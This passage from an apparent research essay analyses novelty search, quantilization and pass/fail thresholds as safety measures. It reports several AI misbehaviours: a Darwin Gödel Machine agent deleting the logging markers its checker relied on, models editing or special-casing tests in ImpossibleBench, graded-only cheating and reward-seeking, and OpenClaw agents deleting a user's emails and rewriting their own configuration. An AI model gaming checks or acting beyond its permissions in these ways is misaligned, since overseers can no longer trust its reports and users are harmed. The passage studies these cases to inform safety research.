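The rise cannot happen all at once. A program that keeps the 100 most novel of 300 candidates can at most triple a candidate's chance of surviving a round, compared with random choice. But fifteen rounds of tripling can multiply to a factor of 14 million, and runs often last hundreds of rounds. Mutation must also produce the behaviour before selection can favour it.

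Novelty search also changes the source of new candidates. In their maze and robot-arm experiments, Doncieux and colleagues generated 5,000 mutated offspring from individual genomes, purely for measurement. They divided the behaviour space into 2,500 cells and recorded how many cells each genome's offspring reached and how evenly they spread. Under novelty search both measures rose and then stayed high, whether the archive stored the most novel offspring or a random sample. The search had selected parents whose offspring scatter widely, so even a single unselected mutation departs further from the original base late in the run than at the start.

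The best defence of novelty ranking is that it may stay close to a different base distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* warns against choosing at random among whole policies that earn high rewards. If one corrupt state gives a very high reward and an agent can reach it in many ways, most high-reward policies may lead to that state, so a random choice among them would usually lead there too. The paper's general quantilizing agent therefore looks for policies that get their rewards from separate groups of states, then picks at random among the states. This spreads the agent's choice over outcomes, much as even coverage of a behaviour space does. The paper proves a guarantee for this rule but describes it as unsuitable for practical use because of the data and computation it needs.

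By the same reasoning, an ideal novelty search over a bounded space is a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every behaviour an equal share. It protects well against a fault that thousands of different genomes exploit in the same way, because those genomes count as one behaviour. It is poor protection against harm that is rare among mutants but common among behaviours. If the walking robots' heights run from 0.9 to 3.0 metres in bands of ten centimetres, 15 of the 21 bands lie above 1.5 metres. Covering the bands evenly puts 71% of robots there, although mutation may produce nine walkers for every hopper. The designer would have to trust the base distribution, but seldom has reason to, because it depends on how the behaviour space divides up heights.

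### Agents with incentives of their own

In some searches the candidates are agents that learn or plan, and the mildness of the search does not determine how hard those agents optimize. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter wants, including safety. The *explicit incentives* are the pressures the algorithm applies. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents in effect pursue. In ordinary search, the explicit incentives usually translate the ideal objective directly, so an experimenter who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, they are closer to a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good.

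Their case study is biological evolution, which they treat as if its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with that objective. Evolution produced humans with desires, such as hunger and sexual attraction, that tended to help their ancestors reproduce. Today those desires match the incentive only loosely. People use birth control, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

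A viability threshold and a novelty ranking are both explicit incentives. A walker that tries to travel as far as it can will pass a ten-metre threshold, and so will one that stops at ten metres, so the program cannot tell them apart by whether they pass. The threshold may even favour the maximizer, which passes more reliably when results vary. Arbital would not call such a search mild, because it counts optimization by "daemons", meaning optimizers that arise inside a system or its surroundings, just as it counts optimization by machines an agent builds.

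Ecoffet and colleagues reply that a gap between the search's incentives and the agent's may be desirable. AI safety researchers often worry about a machine bound to a trivial goal, such as a hypothetical one that turns the planet into paperclips even though it could understand that paperclips don't matter. Humans partly escaped a similar constraint by using reason, which evolved because it helped them survive, to question their desires and build cultures around justice, love and creativity. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth comes from humans transcending evolution's incentive, and that designers may want the products of open-ended search to do the same.

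The example shows that such a gap can turn out well, at least in the judgement of the species concerned. It doesn't show a designer how to make it turn out well, and an agent that outgrows a pass mark also loses whatever restraint the pass mark supplied. Ecoffet and colleagues say the hope depends on unsettled questions, including how likely evolution is to produce morality like ours and whether there are objective moral truths that rational agents would converge on. They also grant that there is relatively strong philosophical support for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very capable optimizer could pursue almost any goal, however meaningless.

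Their evidence on control is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the intended problem. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets rules and conditions without choosing the products. One of the experiments they propose would measure how much such a designer can foresee by running a search for a while, copying its state, and continuing the copies with different random numbers to see how far their results diverge.

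They also propose a benchmark in which a novelty search must find as many novel policies as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes a robot into a wall. An ordinary viability threshold can't prevent these crashes, because the program has to run a policy to find out whether it crashes the robot. If 1% of new policies crash, the chance of 1,000 evaluations without a crash is about 1 in 23,000. Crashes in simulation do no harm, but a physical robot would be damaged before the threshold rejected the policy.

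To do well on the benchmark, a search has to predict which candidates will crash before it runs them. That prediction is a proxy, and novelty pressure strains it by moving the search towards behaviours unlike any it has tried, where the predictor has the least data. A related benchmark in the same paper gives the program lists of desirable and undesirable kinds of product. The program must find high-scoring examples of the desirable kinds without ever discovering high-scoring examples of the undesirable ones, perhaps by using what is known about how the kinds relate. Both benchmarks would test whether a search can avoid regions of the space, which is a stronger requirement than discarding what it finds there.

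### Limits on each measured feature

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports from experience that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and has a human guide it. Ecoffet and colleagues note that human selection takes a lot of effort, and leave open whether it makes the products safer. Fixed limits on each measured feature stop the frontier from moving outward indefinitely with less effort.

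Limits can also restore a cap on probabilities if they are tight enough. The table gives the largest factor by which any combination of measured features becomes likelier, assuming that each feature follows an independent bell curve before selection and that novelty search then covers the permitted range evenly.

| Limits, in standard deviations either side of the average | One feature | Ten features |
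|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.5 million |
| 4 | 930 | 5 × 10²⁹ |

The limits account for very little of this. With ten features and limits at two standard deviations, 63% of unselected candidates pass, so the limits alone would give a cap of 1.6. Covering the permitted range evenly raises the cap to 4.5 million. A designer who wants a meaningful cap has to measure few features or keep the search close to ordinary values, and the cap does not apply to features outside the behaviour space.

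### A mark for novelty

Another repair is to set a threshold for novelty, like the one for distance. A candidate passes if it is novel enough, and extra novelty gives no further advantage. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) includes such a minimum in its novelty search, which maps the range of behaviours a computing material can show. The population tends to meander around known behaviours until a candidate exceeds the minimum. The search still rewards novelty as well, so it is only a partial precedent.

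Within one round, a novelty threshold removes the advantage of extremes. A robot that rises 1.3 metres and one that rises 5 metres are equally acceptable if both are at least ten centimetres from anything in the archive. But the archive grows, so a fixed threshold behaves like a moving one. On an unbounded line with a threshold of one step, an offspring that steps back onto an archived position fails, and one that steps outwards passes. The search travels 10,000 steps in 10,000 generations, as far as it does when it ranks by novelty.

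The repair works better in a bounded space, because the search eventually has to stop. At most 22 heights spaced ten centimetres apart fit between 0.9 and 3.0 metres, and once the archive has filled that range, no candidate can pass. But by then the search has also visited the top of the range.

### Sampling passers from the base

The most direct repair is to choose among the designs that pass in proportion to their probability under a trusted base distribution. If that distribution is uniform, a small change to the reproduction rule is enough. Van Nimwegen and colleagues describe a "blind ant" that walks over the network of passing genotypes. It picks a neighbouring genotype at random, moves there if that genotype passes, and otherwise stays put. Over time it visits every passing genotype equally often. A "myopic ant" picks only among the neighbours that pass, so it visits each genotype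 in proportion to its number of passing neighbours.

In the five-design network, the hub gets 20% of the blind ant's time, 50% of the myopic ant's, and 33% of an ordinary evolving population. Which ant's rule a program follows depends on how it handles failed offspring, which could easily look like a programming detail. If a parent tries again until it produces a passing offspring, the program follows the myopic rule. If the parent keeps its own place whenever its offspring fails, the program follows the blind rule, and robust designs lose their advantage.

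If the base is uneven, the program must also reject some passing offspring. When mutation is equally likely in both directions, it can replace a parent x with a less typical passing offspring y with probability b(y)/b(x), and keep x otherwise. Parulekar and Liu use a similar correction when they vary their survivors. The correction requires a usable estimate of b. They get theirs from a distribution fitted to the model's internal states, and they note that their method keeps its theoretical guarantee only as far as the fit is accurate. The walk must also be able to reach every passing candidate. In the RNA example, single mutations could not connect a network of 5,169 sequences with the right shape to the main network of 51,028.

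A search of this kind does not reward novelty. The program can reward some novelty and still keep a cap if it quantilizes on novelty, drawing by base probability from the most novel fraction r of the passers. The cap is then 1/(p × r), which is 500 when the pass rate p is 2% and r is 10%. By Taylor's optimality theorem, no other way of choosing passers achieves more novelty on average under the same cap, as long as the archive stays fixed during the choice.

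The cap of 500 holds only if the program returns to the original base for every draw. If it breeds from what it has chosen, the cap rises to 250,000 after two rounds and 125 million after three. A designer could set a total limit in advance and stop the run before the product of the rounds exceeds it. With a limit of a million, this search would end after two rounds, which would leave little room for anything like the long series of courses on which POET's agents built up their skills.

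## Pass marks and novelty in current AI systems

Some researchers now evolve AI agents for 80 rounds or more, producing new agents from those selected in earlier rounds. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved programs that write software, including their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for most real changes, so the Darwin version makes a change, then tests the result.

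### How a new agent enters the archive

Each agent consists of a language model, which stays the same throughout, and the code around it, such as prompts and tools. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
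3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

The last step is a lenient viability threshold. On SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, 51.3% of new agents passed, so the threshold applied just under one bit of selection per round. An agent that passes stays in the archive permanently, even if it solves fewer tasks than its parent.

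The score comes back in when the program picks parents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is how many working children it already has. With no children, an agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth. After nine working children, that advantage is almost gone.

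Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it is much weaker than the novelty in novelty search. The program has no behaviour space and never compares what two agents do. An agent gets the full bonus until it has a working child and loses half of it after the first, whether the agent is a near-copy of its parent or highly original. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore combines a pass mark with a ranking by score, which it moderates by favouring agents that have had few turns.

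### What raised the scores

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which has exercises in several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part changed. (The Polyglot figures here are for a subset of 50 tasks, on which the first agent solved 14%.)

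| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last version comes close to using a pass mark alone, since every working child replaces its parent regardless of score. Only 32.5% of its new agents passed on SWE-bench, so the mark applied about 1.6 bits of selection pressure per round, more than in the full method. The score still hardly moved, because all of that pressure only kept agents able to edit code. The comparison is imperfect because dropping the archive also prevents the search from returning to an earlier agent after a bad edit.

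Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalysed the public logs and found more evidence that the gains come from the ranking. The Darwin Gödel Machine usually shows the editing process one of the parent's failures, chosen at random. If the edits were aimed at that failure, they should fix it more often than they fix the parent's other failures. Across 145 edits, they fixed the failure shown 8.3% of the time and the other failures 11.6% of the time. A typical SWE-bench edit in the full method repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six.

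He then simulated the runs with edits that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt but made no difference on average. Selection by score alone took the best simulated agent to 51% in the median run, close to the 50% that Zhang and colleagues observed. The simulation takes its settings from the same logs, so it shows that selection over undirected edits would be enough to explain the gain, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

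The logs also contain something like the selection for reliable passing that van Nimwegen and colleagues found in RNA. In the full SWE-bench run, the share of new agents that worked rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second. When the first agent did all the editing, the share fell from 42% to 23%. This pattern has been compared to the evolution of mutational robustness, but the parent-selection rule works against such robustness. Only working children reduce an agent's weight, so a parent whose edits always fail keeps its full bonus. A simpler explanation is that agents selected for coding skill are better at editing themselves.

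The gains on SWE-bench are probably real. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent with the same model. An agent that had merely learned to exploit its benchmark would be unlikely to do that. In the same kind of test with two other models, the best Polyglot agent led the first agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points, so much of its gain was specific to one model.

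### A perfect score with the fault still there

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the method to fix a fault. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and result instead of running the tool. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

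Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications. Against instructions, it had removed the code that added the markers, so the checker had nothing to find even though the fault remained.

The entry mark could not have caught this, since the agent still ran and could still edit code. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. Even with the functions hidden, the agents controlled the log that the functions relied on.

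### What the successors changed

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that proposes and makes improvements, part of which was fixed by hand in the original system. The new version did about as well as the original on coding and much better in other areas. Its accuracy at predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper rose from 0% to 71% on unseen tasks, though the first agent scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the right format. Its skill at improving agents also carried over to grading mathematics solutions, which was not part of the earlier runs.

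In the main experiments, agents could not change how the program tested them or picked parents. *Hyperagents* gives safety as one reason for this, and lists making those parts editable as future work, with some preliminary trials. If an agent could edit its own pass mark, lowering the mark would be easier than getting better. The agents also had no access to the final test tasks, though the paper acknowledges that this does not stop them from gaming the training score.

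Other successors mostly change how the search ranks or edits agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because a good coder may be poor at producing better coders. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes two more successors. Group-Evolving Agents combines different branches of the family tree, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer alongside the coder to supply an extra signal. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) adds a pool of failed tasks and a choice of editing strategies. These changes make the search for high scores more efficient, but none of them uses the pass mark to limit that search.

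### Training on pass/fail tests

A far more common pass mark is the reward used to train language models on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a task many times, a program marks each attempt pass or fail, and training makes the passing attempts more likely. As Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* points out, the program checks only the final result, so training reinforces an attempt that cheats as much as one that does the work.

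Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts at a hard task, and cheating passes the tests 90% of the time while honest work passes 10% of the time. Cheating then accounts for 8% of the passing attempts. If training makes the model reproduce its passing attempts in proportion, that share rises to 45% in the second round and 88% in the third. Real training changes the model less in each round and also improves its honest attempts, which shrinks the advantage of cheating. But if a task has a faulty test that no honest answer can pass, every passing attempt is a cheat, so the reward reinforces only cheating.

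In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks on purpose. They took problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter programming puzzles, and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version they changed a single expected answer. In the "conflicting" version they added a second test that required a different answer to the same question. They told the models to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any model that passed had cheated.

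GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others left the tests unchanged but wrote code that detected them and returned the outputs they required.

Several changes reduced the cheating:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions (conflicting LiveCodeBench) | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% |
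| An option to stop and ask for human help (conflicting SWE-bench) | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% |
| Hiding the tests (SWE-bench) | Near zero, but models also did worse on ordinary tasks |
| Making the tests read-only (SWE-bench) | Stopped edits to the tests, but not other cheats |

The stop option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions also did less on SWE-bench than on the short puzzles.

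ImpossibleBench tests finished models, so it can't show that pass/fail rewards made them cheat. It does show how little a trainer can learn from a pass about how the model got there. A binary reward doesn't guarantee mild optimization, because the model can still gain by passing more often, like the agent that keeps guarding its pink car. The success of the stop option suggests that having only two grades is also a weakness, since an accurate report that the task is impossible earns the same as a bad answer.

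Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes more direct evidence on the effects of training. In an Anthropic study of August 2026, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The damage depended on whether the model was being graded. It cheated freely on graded tasks, but on safety tests unrelated to grading it was no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused to do.

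More varied tasks may not fix the problem. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes a model more likely to develop reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how to earn reward. In the essay's toy model, enough variety makes up for a low starting probability of such reasoning.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each success makes a strategy 10% more common relative to the rest, and training allows 100 successes. With one environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards both grow about 14,000-fold. With ten environments, the trick succeeds only ten times and grows 2.6-fold, while the general habit still grows 14,000-fold, so the habit can end up more common even if it starts out a thousand times rarer.

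Varied tasks protect against narrow tricks, but they also give a strategy aimed at the test itself more practice. General skill at the tasks themselves also works across environments, so variety should help it too. Which gains more presumably depends on how often the tests reward something other than doing the task well. This matters for open-ended systems such as POET, which routinely generate varied tasks.

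### Thresholds as safety floors

Designers can also use thresholds deliberately to restrain a model. In 2025, Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues proposed SITAlign in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs: Satisficing Alignment at Inference-Time*. As the model writes its answer, SITAlign maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, and applies Simon's idea of satisficing to the others, such as harmlessness, which only have to stay above set levels. The model needs no retraining.

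On a dataset of safety-related questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign beat the leading method for balancing several objectives by 22.3% in how often its answers won or tied on helpfulness, while still meeting the harmlessness threshold. A floor seems to match what the designer wants here better than a weighted sum, in which enough extra helpfulness can offset any amount of harm.

This is satisficing on the secondary scores only. The main score has no upper limit, so the method offers no protection if helpfulness is the faulty proxy. The floor also protects only what the designer specifies; the robots, for example, needed separate limits on height and joint force. Where the most helpful answers are also the riskiest, maximizing helpfulness pushes the harmlessness score down towards the floor. Errors in that score then matter most, because the answers that barely pass will include many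 whose scores are too high. Setting the floor higher than necessary would leave some margin for these errors.

### Can a system pass once and stay safe?

SITAlign applies its floor to a fixed model. Open-ended systems keep changing, and researchers disagree about what this implies. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that superhuman AI will need open-endedness. Existing models learn from fixed collections of human data, which may soon run short. They say a system must create and test its own knowledge to go beyond this data.

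The paper defines open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system's outputs and tries to predict the next ones. To count as open-ended, the system has to meet two conditions.

- *Novelty*: if the observer stops learning at some point, there is always a later output that is harder to predict than any given earlier one.
- *Learnability*: the more past outputs the observer has studied, the better the observer predicts future ones.

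A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because an observer who knows it is static has nothing more to learn. One that keeps switching between unrelated channels fails the learnability condition. Hughes and colleagues call learnability a generalization of the minimal criterion, but the resemblance is loose. A minimal criterion removes individual candidates. Learnability describes a whole sequence and removes nothing, so a learnable sequence can still contain dangerous discoveries.

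Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the risks. They want people to guide open-ended systems towards knowledge that humans can understand and benefit from, and they consider human observers the most important for safety. A superhuman system with a better memory could still find its own outputs learnable after people could no longer follow them.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, start from the same definition and draw a more worried conclusion, building on the tension between control and creativity that Ecoffet and colleagues described. Let R(A) be the harm that an observer, knowing only what is known today, expects from a future output A. An output is acceptable if R(A) is no more than some limit ε. Safety certification fails if there is an earlier output A₁ and a later output A₂ such that

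R(A₁) ≤ ε but R(A₂) > ε

so that passing the threshold now says little about what comes later.

The formula describes a way open-ended systems could fail, but it doesn't show that they will, because nothing in the definition links novelty to harm. A program that composed stranger and stranger melodies could satisfy both conditions forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that their parallel claim about alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. The definition also doesn't imply that outputs become unpredictable without limit. The observer's error could rise from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and so on, always increasing but never reaching 1.

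The formula also leaves out the most worrying case, in which the observer's estimate of R(A₂) is mistakenly low. This is most likely when A₂ is unlike anything the observer has seen. The formula evaluates both outputs using today's knowledge, so an observer who could work out R(A₂) would foresee the danger and could stop the run.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a small example. Its check for imaginary tool calls worked only until one agent stopped adding the markers the check relied on. The program tested every new agent, but this didn't help because the test no longer measured what it was meant to measure. So the argument of Sheth and colleagues is stronger as a warning about tests than as a theorem about novelty.

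Their own examples are mostly evidence about long-running agents that can change or lose their own instructions. In one, OpenClaw, an AI agent with access to a user's email, began deleting messages after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask before acting. In another, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Both are good reasons not to rely on a single check before deployment, but neither agent was searching for novelty.

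Even a system that never changed would be hard to certify for a long run. If 0.3% of its outputs were harmful, the first 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of containing none. Testing 1,000 outputs and finding no harm therefore can't rule out such a rate with much confidence, and at that rate the next 1,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful output. Novelty makes certification harder because later outputs can no longer be assumed to resemble the ones already tested.

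Sheth and colleagues suggest several remedies, including people who monitor the system as it runs, safety constraints within minimal criterion coevolution, and a limit on how much each output may differ from the last. Such a limit gives overseers time to keep up, but small steps can still take the system any distance from where it started, as they did on the unbounded line.

Another of their proposals, keeping exploration within a fixed distance of behaviour already known to be safe, does limit the total, but the search will eventually run out of new things to find. Hughes and colleagues call such systems finitely open-ended. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world and kept producing novelty for about a month before it levelled off.
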